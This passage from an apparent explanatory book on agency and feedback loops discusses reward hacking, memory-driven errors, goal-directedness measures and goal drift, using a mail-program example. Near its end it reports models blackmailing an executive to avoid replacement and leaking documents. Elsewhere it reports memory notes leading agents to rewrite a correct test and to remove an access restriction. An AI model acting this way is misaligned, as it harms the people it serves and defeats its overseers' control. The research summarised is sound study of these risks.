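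Research on planning had assumed that agents exploit regularities they find. Hammond and Converse point out in *Stabilizing Environments to Facilitate Planning and Activity* (1991) that an agent can also create and maintain regularities. Hammond, Converse and Grass returned to the subject in *The stabilization of environments* (1995).

The mail program could put a job number in the subject line of every message so that it can match each reply to the right job. If adding the number takes one second and saves 20 seconds of searching per reply, this saves time overall if more than one message in 20 gets a reply.

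Other people may have to adapt to the order an agent imposes. If the program accepted only enquiries on a standard form, its mail would become much easier to process. But clients with unusual jobs might give up and go elsewhere, and the program would then receive mail from fewer people.

### Robots that gather pucks

When several agents share an environment, each one changes what the others sense. Stigmergy is coordination through traces that agents leave in that environment, without direct messages. The French biologist Pierre-Paul Grassé introduced the term in 1959 to describe how termites build. A termite is more likely to drop a ball of mud where it senses other mud balls, so a few random piles grow into columns.

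In 1994, Beckers, Holland and Deneubourg, in *From Local Actions to Global Tasks*, tested the principle on robots. They laid out 81 pucks in a regular grid on a square floor, 2.5 metres on each side. Each robot had a C-shaped gripper that pushed pucks along, and it followed three rules:

- If it detects an obstacle, it turns away through a random angle. This rule has priority, and pucks don't count as obstacles.
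- If three or more pucks press against the gripper, it backs away for one second, which leaves the pucks behind, and turns through a random angle.
- Otherwise it drives straight ahead.

The robots exchanged no signals and had no map, but groups of every size from one to five eventually gathered all the pucks into a single pile.

A robot that carries two pucks adds them to any cluster it runs into, and the chance of running into a cluster grows with the cluster's radius. A cluster of 36 pucks has three times the radius of a cluster of four, so it is three times as likely to receive the robot's load. A robot can remove pucks only by clipping a cluster's edge, which becomes slightly less likely as the cluster grows. Large clusters therefore gain more pucks and lose fewer, and every delivery increases their advantage.

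The average time to finish fell as the group grew from one robot to three, then rose with four and five. Beckers and his co-workers attributed the rise to encounters between robots, which occupied both robots for about four seconds each time. In a 20-minute count, a fourth robot added 20 robot-minutes of work, but it also added just over 100 encounters, which used up more than 13 of those minutes. Robots that met near a cluster sometimes destroyed it as they turned away from each other. Each group size had only three runs, so the best number of robots is uncertain, and it would presumably differ on a larger floor.

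These robots are a harder case for Powers than the lamp. The gripper's switch registers three pucks in the same way whether they belong to a cluster of three or of 80. The robots can't detect that they have finished, so they keep taking a puck or two from the pile and bringing them back. No robot perceives the pile, so none can be controlling its perception of it. The pile forms because the robots' actions rearrange the pucks on the floor, which changes what the robots sense and do next. A designer who examined only the robots' sensors and rules could easily miss this loop.

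Physical details of the loop matter too. Song (2013) repeated the task with square pucks because they form clusters differently from round ones. Beckers and colleagues found that they could choose the pile's location by putting down a saucer as a starting point. Three robots then finished in 126 minutes, slightly longer than their average without it. But when they put down a plate and a saucer as competing starting points, the plate ended up on top of most of the pucks and the robots began to push the saucer towards it, although nobody had thought of either dish as something the robots could move.

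### Predictions that alter what they predict

Acting on a prediction changes later input. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank that charges an applicant a high interest rate because it judges them likely to default. The high rate makes default more likely, and the bank's records then appear to confirm its judgement.

The usual response to changing data is to retrain the model, which changes the data again. Perdomo and colleagues write D(θ) for the data that results when people act on a model with settings θ. Retraining that model picks the settings with the lowest error on D(θ). The model is stable if retraining returns θ.

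Their main theorem gives a condition for retraining to settle on a single stable model:

ε < γ/β

Here ε is the sensitivity, an upper limit on how far the data can shift for each unit of change in the model. γ is the minimum curvature of the error function, and β limits how fast that function's slope can change when the model or the data change. Each retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ, so this ratio corresponds to the size of 1 − k in the heating example. Perdomo and colleagues also show that retraining can fail to settle when the condition doesn't hold.

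In a small case adapted from their example of a biased coin, the mail program scores each enquiry by its chance of becoming a paid job. If every enquiry scored 50 per cent, those from regular clients would have a 70 per cent chance of becoming jobs and those from new clients a 30 per cent chance. But the manager answers high-scoring enquiries first, so a score above 50 raises the real chance, and a score below 50 lowers it, by a quarter of the score's distance from 50. The program starts by scoring every enquiry at 50 per cent and retrains after each round.

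| Round | Score for regular clients | Share that became jobs | Score for new clients | Share that became jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 70 | 50 | 30 |
| 2 | 70 | 75 | 30 | 25 |
| 3 | 75 | 76.25 | 25 | 23.75 |
| 4 | 76.25 | 76.56 | 23.75 | 23.44 |

The scores settle at about 76.7 and 23.3. Here β and γ are equal and ε is 0.25, so the condition holds comfortably and each round cuts the remaining distance to a quarter. The final scores match the outcomes exactly, but the manager's reaction to the scores accounts for 6.7 percentage points of the difference for each group. She can't see this from the records, because they contain no enquiries that she handled without a score.

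Other scores can be more accurate than the stable ones. If the program gave regular clients 90 and new clients 10, the real shares would be 80 and 20. Every score would be wrong by ten points, but the average squared error would fall from 0.179 to 0.170, because the exaggerated scores would make outcomes more one-sided and therefore easier to predict.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that stable and optimal models are close together when the sensitivity is low and the error function is well behaved, but otherwise they can be far apart. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) includes a case where the stable model's extra error has no upper limit, and another where retraining converges on the worst model.

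Some predictions never settle. If clients see a prediction that Friday will be busy, they may wait until Monday to write. The retrained program then predicts a quiet Friday, and they all write on Friday. Perdomo and colleagues describe an abstract version in which the prediction alternates between 1 and 0 forever.

### Learners that gain by changing their own inputs

Retraining won't find the exaggerated scores, because each round only fits the data left by the previous one, but a process that compares models by their results in use could. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, investigated when learners start to gain this way. They call a change that an algorithm causes in its own inputs "auto-induced distributional shift", and the incentive for it hidden if the learner behaves as though the incentive didn't exist.

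One of their tests is a version of the prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its past self. Cooperating lowers the current round's reward by 0.5 and raises the next round's by 1. An agent that always cooperates averages 0 per round, and one that always defects averages −0.5. The researchers set the agent to consider only the current reward, so it should defect.

Ordinary learners almost never cooperated. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. The rewards stayed the same, and each learner still optimised only its immediate reward, but with large populations and frequent replacement the learners often cooperated. Those that had cooperated in the previous round tended to have higher rewards when the program compared them, so it copied them more often. Population-based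 training had the same effect in a second test, where a learner could make one quantity easier to predict by mispredicting another.

Experiments can also expose such an incentive without selection. In one set of runs, a lone learner kept cooperating 80 to 90 per cent of the time in three runs out of five. It usually repeated its last action, so the rewards of earlier cooperation arrived while it was cooperating again, and it credited them to the current action.

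As a remedy, Krueger and colleagues moved the learners between copies of the environment, so that the next learner to arrive benefited from each investment. This reduced cooperation to nearly normal levels in most settings, though cooperation still reached 20 per cent with ten learners and replacement at every step.

The remedy failed in a simulated news service where showing an article increased a reader's interest in its topic, and readers who disliked what they saw visited less. Population-based training improved the recommender's accuracy faster, but it also sped up changes in readers' interests and in the mix of readers. Once accuracy passed 60 per cent, it caused more change than ordinary training did at the same accuracy. The researchers had built both kinds of change into the simulation, so the result shows that selection can increase them, but not how large the effect is in a real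 news service.

A supplier of mail programs could create this kind of selection by accident. Suppose it tries 20 versions at different bureaus and keeps those that answer the largest share of enquiries within a day. A version that handles difficult enquiries badly will lose the clients who send them. Its remaining mail will be easier, so it will answer a larger share within a day. The supplier would then install that version everywhere.

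### Agents that read their own traces

A language-model agent's output can change its later behaviour without retraining, because the harness puts earlier output back into the prompt. In the main example in *Feedback Loops With Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking* (Pan, Jones and colleagues, 2024), an agent posts on Twitter to attract engagement, rereads its earlier posts and makes the next ones more controversial. This increases both engagement and toxicity.

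*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), a later paper, reports that models make more errors when the text returned to them contains their own earlier mistakes. Asking a model to check its work didn't completely remove the effect. Showing it only the most recent turns helped considerably, and the model kept working correctly for longer when the window was shorter. That remedy suits tasks where the next step depends only on the current state, but it doesn't suit the mail program, which has to remember what it promised a client last month.

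Most agents that run for weeks therefore condense their history into notes, but this creates another loop. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) compares several ways of keeping a memory. Agents that repeatedly rewrote their notes reached 43.2 per cent accuracy, agents that only added new notes reached 50.0 per cent, and agents that kept the raw record of what they had done reached 76.6 per cent. In the clearest case, an agent became worse at the same problems it had based its notes on. Each rewrite started from the previous version, so small overgeneralisations accumulated.

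The two studies seem to support opposite recommendations, since a raw record contains every past error, but this may be because they tested different tasks. A sensible compromise is for the bureau to store the original messages in full and have the program look up the relevant ones, instead of loading everything or relying on a summary.

False notes are hard for an agent to notice. *MemDoctor* (2026) inserted wrong values into a model's memory during a conversation. The failure rate rose by 43 percentage points, and 97 per cent of the wrong answers cited the altered record. Four fifths of the wrong values were still in memory at the end. When the model reviewed its failures without being told that the answer was wrong, it found no fault in two thirds of the cases. When told, it mostly blamed the step that produced the answer, because the record seemed to support it. These figures come from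 one model and 20 scenes.

One error can also lead to another. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) distinguishes an existing error that affects behaviour from one that influences a new rule. If the mail program has stopped writing to a client because of a false note that he never reads email, its next summary may record that he "hasn't been in touch for months". The second note looks like independent support for the first. *KEEPER* (2026) proposes a way to train models to write better memories. It calls the survival of such false claims through repeated rewriting "self-consistency bias". It measures whether a method keeps valid facts as well as removing false ones, since an agent could remove every false note by erasing its memory.

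Even a true note can cause harm when an agent applies it to a different task. *The Memory Trap* (2026) describes an agent using Claude Opus 4.7 that wrote a note after deleting a scratch file. In a later task, the note led it to remove a step that restricted access to confidential case files, without asking, in all ten runs. Agents using Claude Sonnet 5 had repaired a series of outdated software tests and noted that the test was what needed fixing. They then met a correct test that had exposed a faulty fraud check. With any of six such notes, the agent rewrote the correct test, but without a memory it left the expected values alone in all 12 sessions. These individual examples don't show how often notes cause harm, but they do show that a note has to record the circumstances in which it applies, as well as being true.

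Deleting a bad note doesn't reverse what the agent did because of it. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) saves matching checkpoints of the agent's context and the environment it controls, so both can return to an earlier state together. The agent then continues with information from the failed attempt. This method improved success rates on long engineering tasks. The mail program could restore its folders this way, but it couldn't recall a message that a client had already read.

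### Checking each path

The manager, or whoever builds her program, can look for these problems before the program starts work.

1. **List everything the agent can alter.** The list should include things that it isn't supposed to alter, such as the plate on the robots' floor. Watching a trial run will probably reveal some that nobody thought of.
2. **Mark what the agent later reads.** Some paths are direct, such as a memory file. Others run through clients who change how they write, through a model's next round of training, or through a supplier that chooses which version to keep.
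3. **Check each path for runaway change.** Estimate how much new input of the same kind one extra unit of output brings back. If the program answers every message and 30 per cent of its answers draw another message, each enquiry leads to 1/(1 − 0.3), or about 1.4, incoming messages. At 90 per cent it leads to 10, and at 100 per cent the exchange never ends.
4. **Check each path for gains from altering the reading alone.** Ask whether the agent could improve a reading while the thing it is meant to measure stayed the same or got worse.

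The table applies the last two steps to some of the paths in this section.

| What the agent alters | How the effect returns | Possible runaway change | Possible gain from the reading alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages it sends | Replies in the mailbox | Two programs thank each other without end | A holding reply counts as an answer |
| Its memory file | The next run's prompt | A wrong note becomes the basis for further notes | It records a job as finished and never checks |
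| Scores for enquiries | Data for retraining | New clients wait longer as their scores fall | Exaggerated scores make outcomes easier to predict |
| Dust on the floor | The robot's dirt sensor | Stronger suction stirs up dust, which triggers stronger suction | It stays on tiles that are always clean |

A runaway feedback loop needs a smaller correction, a pause until the last action has taken effect, or a fixed limit. For the messages, a limit of one automatic reply per sender per day would be enough, whatever the program at the other end does. If an action improves only the sensor reading and not the thing being measured, the agent needs an outside check, like the white cloth on the living-room floor.

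An action's effects on what the agent senses next are hardest to check when they depend on how people respond, because the most important effect may be that people stop doing something. If clients stop writing, the program has no new messages from them to read, so the manager would have to compare this year's list of enquirers with last year's.

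## Testing whether a system has an agenda of its own

A system's effect on its own later input is weak evidence that it has an agenda. Two automatic reply programs that keep replying to each other change their own future input, but few people would say that either has a goal. A tester can start by comparing the system with a full definition of an autonomous agent.

### Five borderline systems

Franklin and Graesser tested their definition on a payroll program, a thermostat and a spelling checker. The table lists their verdicts and adds a chatbot that only answers messages, and the same language model run in a loop with tools. All five take in information and produce output, so they can count as sensing and acting in a broad sense.

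| System | Keeps running? | Possible agenda | Changes what it senses later? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payroll program | No, it runs once and waits for the next call | Paying the staff | Not normally | Not an agent |
| Thermostat | Yes | Holding a temperature | Yes, through the heater | An agent, at the lowest end |
| Spelling checker that corrects as one types | Yes | Correct spelling | Yes, in the text it monitors | Might well be an agent |
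| Chatbot that only answers | Only while it writes a reply | Answering as its training taught it | Yes, through the next message | Narrowly not an agent |
| Same model in a loop | Until the harness stops it | Its task and instructions | Yes, through the results of its tools | An agent |

A payroll program that started itself every month would come closer to running over time, but its output still wouldn't affect its later input. A spelling checker that runs only on request is typically not an agent, for the same reasons as an ordinary payroll program. Franklin and Graesser define agents so broadly that a thermostat counts as one, despite its single action and very simple control, and they accept this strange result.

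The chatbot is harder to rule out as an agent than the payroll program because its answer influences the user's next question. However, Franklin and Graesser also describe agents as not needing anyone else to supply their input or to interpret and use their output, and a chatbot that only answers needs a person for both. The spelling checker monitors the text and determines when to step in, whereas the chatbot produces one reply per message and then stops. This difference weakens the objection that the person is part of the chatbot's environment, as the typist is part of the spelling checker's.

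In a loop, the harness does what a person would otherwise do. The model is still idle between calls, so the agent here is the model plus its harness and files.

The weakness of this exercise is that anyone can fill in the "possible agenda" column for almost any system, including the payroll program. A tester who wants better evidence has to interfere with the system and observe how it responds.

### Swapping the robot's motor commands

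*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions influenced the world differently. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe reduces the flow as well as a valve, but it isn't an agent under this definition because it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider.

The main example is a mouse on ice, with one square to its left and one to its right. The mouse goes the way it chooses with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. Choosing right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and choosing left gets it with probability 0.30. If the ice changes so that the mouse slips three times out of four, the two probabilities swap. A mouse that learns this and starts to choose left has adapted to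 a change in what its actions do.

To apply the test to the cleaning robot, a tester rewires the motors so that the "left" command turns the robot right and the "right" command turns it left. One robot might follow a fixed rule of issuing the "left" command whenever the dock's signal comes from the left. After the swap, it turns away from the signal until its back is to the dock, then drives off, so it fails the test. A second robot records whether each command brought the signal closer to straight ahead. After a few wrong turns, it issues the "right" command instead and reaches the dock, so it passes.

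The same method can show whether an agent pursues something for its own sake or as a means to something else. The tester disconnects the dock from the mains, gives the robot time to learn that docking no longer charges it, and swaps the commands again. If the robot relearns the way to the dock, docking is itself one of its goals; if not, it was using the dock to get charge.

The first robot failed the test, but its engineers might have passed, because they would have written the opposite rule if they had known that the motors were wired the other way round. Kenton and colleagues make the same point about a thermostat connected to a cooler instead of a heater. The thermostat doesn't adapt to the change, so it isn't an agent on their definition, but the thermostat together with the process that created it is. Similarly, they count the training process of a reinforcement-learning system as an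 agent, but generally not the fixed behaviour that training produces. In Shkolnikov's Petri dish, too, it was the population that recovered from a reversed sensor.

Some tests include the process that created the system, because simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from it. *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) instead examines only the finished machine and looks for a consistent way to interpret its internal states as beliefs about a hidden world. The finished machine matters more to a household that wants to know what its robot will do this afternoon. A tester should therefore record whether the robot adapted by itself in the living room or the manufacturer changed it in the next software update.

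A language-model agent could pass the test even after its training has ended, because its prompt keeps changing. If someone swapped a mail program's "archive" and "delete" tools, the program might look for an archived message, find it missing, and start using "delete" to archive. A test mailbox makes it easy to check whether a particular program does this.

A failure is harder to interpret than a success, because the robot may have been trying to reach the dock but been unable to learn the new commands. Kenton and colleagues guarantee a correct result only under strong assumptions, including that every agent makes the best choice available to it after each change. Their procedure also treats two agents with exactly the same goal as one, as in their example of a robot that assists a person and shares the person's goal.

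### How well a goal predicts behaviour

The causal test gives a yes-or-no answer, but in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) propose a score for how strongly a system is directed towards a particular goal. It measures how much better than chance we can predict the system's behaviour by assuming that it is pursuing that goal.

To calculate the score, the tester first needs to know what a system with the goal would do. Assuming perfect choices would be too strict, so MacDermott and colleagues allow every level of competence. For a single decision, the predicted probability of an action a is

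p(a) = exp(β × u(a)) / (sum of exp(β × u) over all the actions),

where u(a) is the average value of the action for the goal. When β is 0, every action is equally likely, and as β rises the best action becomes almost certain. The tester picks the β that predicts the observed behaviour best. The score is the average logarithm of the probabilities it gives to the actions the system took, minus the same average for random guessing.

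If a mouse can go left or right and moves towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time, the best prediction gives that move a probability of 0.8. The prediction's average log probability is then 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50, compared with ln 0.5 = −0.69 for random guessing. The mouse's goal-directedness is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always went for the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options.

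The score doesn't depend on the units of the goal, and it is zero for any goal the system can't affect. It adds up over decisions, so a long task allows a higher score than a short one. If the tester doesn't know the goal, the method can search a class of possible goals for the one that best predicts the system's behaviour.

The score is also the full 0.69 for a mouse that always avoids the cheese, because such consistent avoidance is unlikely to be an accident. MacDermott and colleagues mention that the score could be made negative in such cases, but they leave it unsigned for simplicity. The fixed-rule robot would therefore score just as high for the goal of reaching its dock after the motor swap as before, although it now drives away every time. Because the score and the causal test measure different things, a tester can learn more by using both.

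A low score can also mean that a system lacks skill. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to remove this confusion by comparing what a model achieves with what its own abilities would allow:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of its abilities − random result)

In one test of goal-directedness, a model had to build the tallest tower it could with two blocks from a set of three, four or five. It could measure a block's height as often as it liked, but each reading had a random error of about 10 per cent. In a separate task, the model only had to estimate the height of one block. The researchers used its errors there to simulate the towers it would have built if it had measured as carefully in the building task. Suppose random towers average 15 cm, the simulated ones 17 cm and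 the model's actual ones 16.2 cm. The model improved on random towers by 1.2 cm when it could have improved on them by 2 cm, so its goal-directedness is 1.2/2, or 0.6.

The study tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, running each task 30 times for each number of blocks. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, measured each block once and wrote that it should probably measure more often, but built a poor pair of towers without doing so. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to using their full abilities. Most models fell clearly short on at least some tasks, and the length of the text they had to process didn't explain the shortfall.

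The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four main tasks, which suggests that the score captures something stable about them. The score also differed from plain performance. No model planned and built towers perfectly when random disturbances interfered, but two did about as well as their abilities allowed. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its results, but they stayed well below what it could have achieved.

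These models date from early 2025 or before, and newer ones may score very differently. Everitt and colleagues left out reasoning models, which often invented the environment's responses. Their measure also covers only the goal in the prompt. If developers trained a model to keep its answers short, skipping measurements would serve that goal at the expense of the one in the prompt. A low score could therefore indicate a competing agenda rather than the lack of one.

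*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports more direct signs of such competition. The model GPT-OSS-20B had to move through grids, given as text, to a goal square. When a locked door blocked the way, it fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When the researchers removed the door, the key became useless, but the model still picked it up in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its wrong moves were towards the key. The researchers suggest that the model had learned from games that keys mean progress, and that the instruction in the prompt didn't always override this.

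The researchers also trained a small network to reconstruct the grid from the model's internal activity. The resulting map was blurred, but on average it placed both the model and the goal within about two squares of their true positions. On average across grid types, 58 per cent of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the reconstructed one. Many mistakes might therefore come from a poor map and not from a failure to pursue the goal, although with only four possible moves, some could fit the map by coincidence. Altering the internal activity changed the model's choices only when the researchers altered every layer at once. Arghal and colleagues accept that they haven't established that the map causes the moves.

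### Whether designed goals are borrowed

On one view, a machine could do well on all these tests and still have no agenda of its own. Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009) argue in *Defining Agency* that an agent must distinguish itself from its surroundings, be the source of its own activity, and regulate that activity by norms. *Transforming Agency* (2024) explains that, in their argument, these norms come from the process by which the system produces and sustains itself.

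A bacterium that runs out of food can no longer maintain its membrane and falls apart, so finding food is good for the bacterium itself. By contrast, a freezing room need not affect the thermostat, whose target of 20 degrees matters to the household that set it. *A Matter of Time* (2026) similarly compares a flame, a hurricane, a thermostat and a cell. All four can behave stably, but calling them all agents would hide the difference between norms a system generates and functions a user imposes on it.

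The cleaning robot's need for charge resembles a norm of the first kind, since the robot stops working without it. Unlike a starved animal, though, a robot with a flat battery stays intact and works again once somebody recharges it. A robot that also repaired and replaced its own worn parts would come closer to what Barandiaran and his co-authors require. Tomczyk notes in *I Act Therefore I Live?* that their three conditions don't mention being alive, and argues that this approach can count some combinations of people and machines as agents.

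Animals didn't choose their drives either. Evolution gave them hunger, much as an engineer gave the robot its battery gauge. Barandiaran and colleagues could answer that a drive's origin doesn't matter, only what it does for the system now. For example, a mule is almost always sterile, so its hunger doesn't help pass on its genes, but it still needs food to stay alive.

If an animal's norms come only from keeping itself alive, its hunger counts as its own, but some other drives don't. Pacific salmon stop eating, swim upriver, spawn and die, so their urge to spawn wouldn't be their own, which is hard to accept. *Transforming Agency* describes a broader version of the view, in which a network of habits can sustain an identity and generate norms. This version doesn't explain spawning, which a salmon does only once, and it might count some software as having norms of its own. For example, a mail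 program whose notes keep leading it to write similar notes has something like a self-sustaining habit.

Much of this dispute is about what "own" means. Franklin and Graesser require only that the agenda operate inside the agent, and Luck and d'Inverno that the agent generate its goals from its motivations, whereas Barandiaran and his co-authors require the agent's continued existence to be at stake. Both sides could agree that the bacterium falls apart when it fails to find food, that the mail program doesn't when it fails to answer a client, and that the manager can change the program's goals by editing a file, and still disagree about whether the program's agenda is its own.

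Other parts of the dispute are about facts. A tester can find out whether a machine repairs itself, and whether it keeps pursuing a goal after its owner withdraws it. *A Matter of Time* claims that self-maintenance produces a primitive form of anticipation that can guide action. Researchers could test this by comparing systems that maintain themselves with similar ones that don't. An owner has little reason to hope for a machine that meets the stricter standard, since its norms would come from its own survival and would match her needs only by luck.

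### If agency depends on the observer

The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed a different approach. He argued that describing a system as having beliefs and goals is justified to the extent that it helps predict what the system does. Observers can explain a thermostat by its physics or its design, or they can take what he called the intentional stance and treat it as wanting the room to be warm. MacDermott and colleagues based their score on this idea.

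Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, go further and argue that nobody can measure a system's agency without first choosing a frame of reference. A frame consists of four decisions, which the thermostat illustrates:

- **Where the system ends.** The observer could include the heater or leave it out.
- **What can count as a cause.** In a model with only a switch and a room, the thermostat starts the heating. If the model includes the hand that set the dial, the action seems to start there.
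- **Which goals are meaningful.** Even a broken thermostat that always sets 20 degrees behaves as if it had the goal of setting 20 degrees, and one could give a rock the goal of rolling downhill.
- **Which changes count as adapting.** The thermostat's output changes with the temperature, but its rule never does.

The third decision has some mathematical support. A goal that values all outcomes equally is consistent with any behaviour, so an observer can't single out one goal from behaviour without adding a principle, such as a preference for simple explanations. The causal test also depends on a frame. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that if a tester leaves the real goal out of the model, their procedure labels whatever leads directly to it as the goal. If the model had no variable for battery charge, for example, the test would identify sitting on the dock as the robot's goal.

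Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, conclude that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively. They ask whether a mouse that heads for cheese wants this piece of cheese, any cheese, or relief from hunger. They add that calculating a goal-directedness score can become unmanageable when two mice respond to each other. In their view, such a score measures only how well a formal model fits the system.

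*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that treating agency as frame-dependent makes it a property of the observer's perspective instead of the system. *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) similarly criticises approaches based on the intentional stance for not explaining what starts an action.

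The first objection seems too strong. A train's speed also depends on a frame of reference, but once an observer chooses the platform as the frame, the speed is a fact about the train. The comparison is weak in one respect, because physicists can convert a speed from one frame to another and nobody has an equivalent rule for agency. Abel and colleagues call their argument purely philosophical and leave open how to describe frames mathematically and how to choose one.

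Even if they are right, a tester can still establish a lot by stating the frame first. The definition of an agent doesn't affect whether the robot reversed its commands after the motor swap or how many attempts it needed. A tester can also compare two possible goals by finding a situation where they call for different actions. For instance, "clean the floor" and "keep the dirt reading low" predict the same behaviour until someone tapes over the sensor. Some questions will stay open, because two goals that call for the same action in every situation tried, like Rajcic and Søgaard's cheese and relief from hunger, remain equally good explanations.

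The manager of the translation bureau could test her mail program this way. She would first write down how long she had observed it and what she counted as part of it, such as the model, the harness and the memory file but not her instructions. She could then report that the program needed three messages to adapt when she swapped two of its tools, and that it switched to a new task as soon as she edited the instructions. Readers who count the instructions as part of the program could call the switch a change to the agent itself, and others could call it obedience, but both could repeat her test and expect the same behaviour.

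## Testing whether the agent still serves its owner

The manager of the translation bureau can find out what goal her mail program pursues and still not know whether it helps her. A program that adapts when its tools are swapped and works steadily towards one goal may be filling her week with meetings she doesn't want. An agent can depart from its owner's purpose in four ways, each with different signs.

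| Departure | Example | What a tester would see |
|---|---|---|
| The owner stated the goal badly | Told to offer clients the earliest free hour, the program books meetings over the manager's lunch | The fault appears from the first run and goes away when she rewrites the instruction |
| The agent pursues the goal past its limits | Locked out of a client's booking page, it logs in with a password from an old message | The agent behaves well until something blocks it, and worse as the task gets harder |
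| The agent drifts from the goal | After weeks of complaints about prices, it starts to quote below the bureau's rates | Early work is correct, later work isn't, and a fresh start restores the behaviour |
| The agent acquires a subgoal of its own | It asks for access to more folders whatever job it has | The same extra aim turns up in unrelated tasks, including ones that don't need it |

A low quote in the third week may come from drift, or from a kind of job that the program's instructions don't cover. To find out which, the manager could give the same enquiry to a copy of the program with an empty history. If the copy also quotes too low, the instructions are probably at fault.

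### Drift in a trading simulation

Goal drift is an agent's gradual departure from its assigned goal during a long run. To measure it, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, had language-model agents manage shares for an invented firm. The standing instructions set one goal, such as lowering the carbon emissions of the companies in the portfolio. Emails and news articles then pushed the agent towards a rival goal, such as profit, without ordering it to switch. No share served both goals, so the agent had to choose between them.

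The drift score compares the agent's purchases under pressure with those in a quiet run. If the agent spends 80 per cent of its available money on suitable shares in the quiet run and 60 per cent under pressure, its drift score is 0.2, out of a maximum of 1. A separate score counts unsuitable shares that the agent should have sold but kept.

Arike and colleagues tested four models from Anthropic and OpenAI, with 20 runs per condition. When the instructions simply stated the goal, drift scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 for lower emissions. Adding that this was the agent's "one and only goal", and that it should ignore the other, removed nearly all the drift.

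In a harder version, the agent had to pursue profit until the fund reached a certain size and then switch to cutting emissions. The longer the first phase lasted, the more the agents kept pursuing profit after they were supposed to switch. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 quarters of simulated trading. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never scored above zero for drift in its purchases in 240 runs, even when the first phase lasted 64 quarters and more than 90,000 tokens (the word fragments in which a model processes text).

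Agents drifted more by failing to sell old shares than by buying the wrong new ones. An owner who checks only new actions would miss this. For example, the mail program might stop offering a discount the manager had withdrawn, but never correct the quotes it had already sent.

Agents may drift because their instructions have less influence as more text follows them. To test this, Arike and colleagues replaced the first phase with a single message of the same length that repeated one token. Most drift scores fell well below their original level, so the amount of intervening text doesn't explain much on its own. When the researchers instead replaced the agent's earlier replies with random text, scores rose with the number of such replies. They infer that agents tend to copy the pattern of their own past behaviour, but they call this evidence only suggestive because most of the correlations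 weren't statistically significant. An agent that copies the random text also can't trade, so it gets the maximum drift score even if it isn't pursuing the rival goal.

*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the simulation with newer models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Under pressure alone, all the newer models kept to the profit goal for 30 quarters, apart from minor fluctuations. The researchers then had them take over from GPT-4o mini after it had drifted. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued the drift. Some others stated the right goal but didn't fully return to it. Only GPT-5.1 resisted drift consistently across the tests.

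In another test, the researchers changed the goal in the standing instructions from profit to emissions after 15 quarters but kept the history. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing the old goal. Editing the mail program's instructions may therefore not be enough to redirect a job in progress, and the manager would do better to start a new run as well.

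Some apparent drift came from unclear instructions. GPT-5-mini fell short of its goal until Menon and colleagues clarified that its budget included the shares it already held. It then followed the goal consistently.

The score also doesn't measure whether the assigned goal is what the owner wants. In a second simulation, agents had to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones in an emergency room, and an agent that moved a critically ill uninsured patient to the front counted as drifting. Most of the newer models drifted little. A hospital might well prefer an agent that did drift, so a low score is a good sign only if the assigned goal matches what the owner wants. Both studies also used simple choices between two goals, and Menon and colleagues ran each condition only five or ten times.

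### When the goal conflicts with the owner's wishes

An agent that holds firmly to its goal can still act against its owner when the owner gets in the way. In the Anthropic study *Agentic Misalignment*, Lynch and colleagues (2025) gave 16 models from several companies access to email at invented firms. In the best-known scenario, the agent's instructions were to advance American industrial competitiveness. The agent then learned from emails that the firm was changing direction, that an executive planned to replace the agent at five that afternoon, and that he was having an affair.

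In 100 runs per model, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each blackmailed the executive 96 times, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta each did so 80 times, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 79 times. Some models used blackmail when they faced only replacement, and some leaked confidential documents when they faced only a conflict of goals. The researchers saw no such behaviour when the models faced neither pressure. Instructions that ruled out these actions reduced them but didn't eliminate them.

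Critics object that the scenario is contrived. Lynch and colleagues concede that it gave the agent few options, and that presenting the affair alongside the replacement may have hinted that the agent should use the affair to prevent the replacement. Summerfield and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from a Chimp*, complain more generally that research on scheming by AI systems relies too much on anecdotes, lacks proper controls and describes machines in human terms. For example, Anthropic's post attributes the harmful behaviour to "deliberate strategic reasoning", in a passage that *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) reprints.

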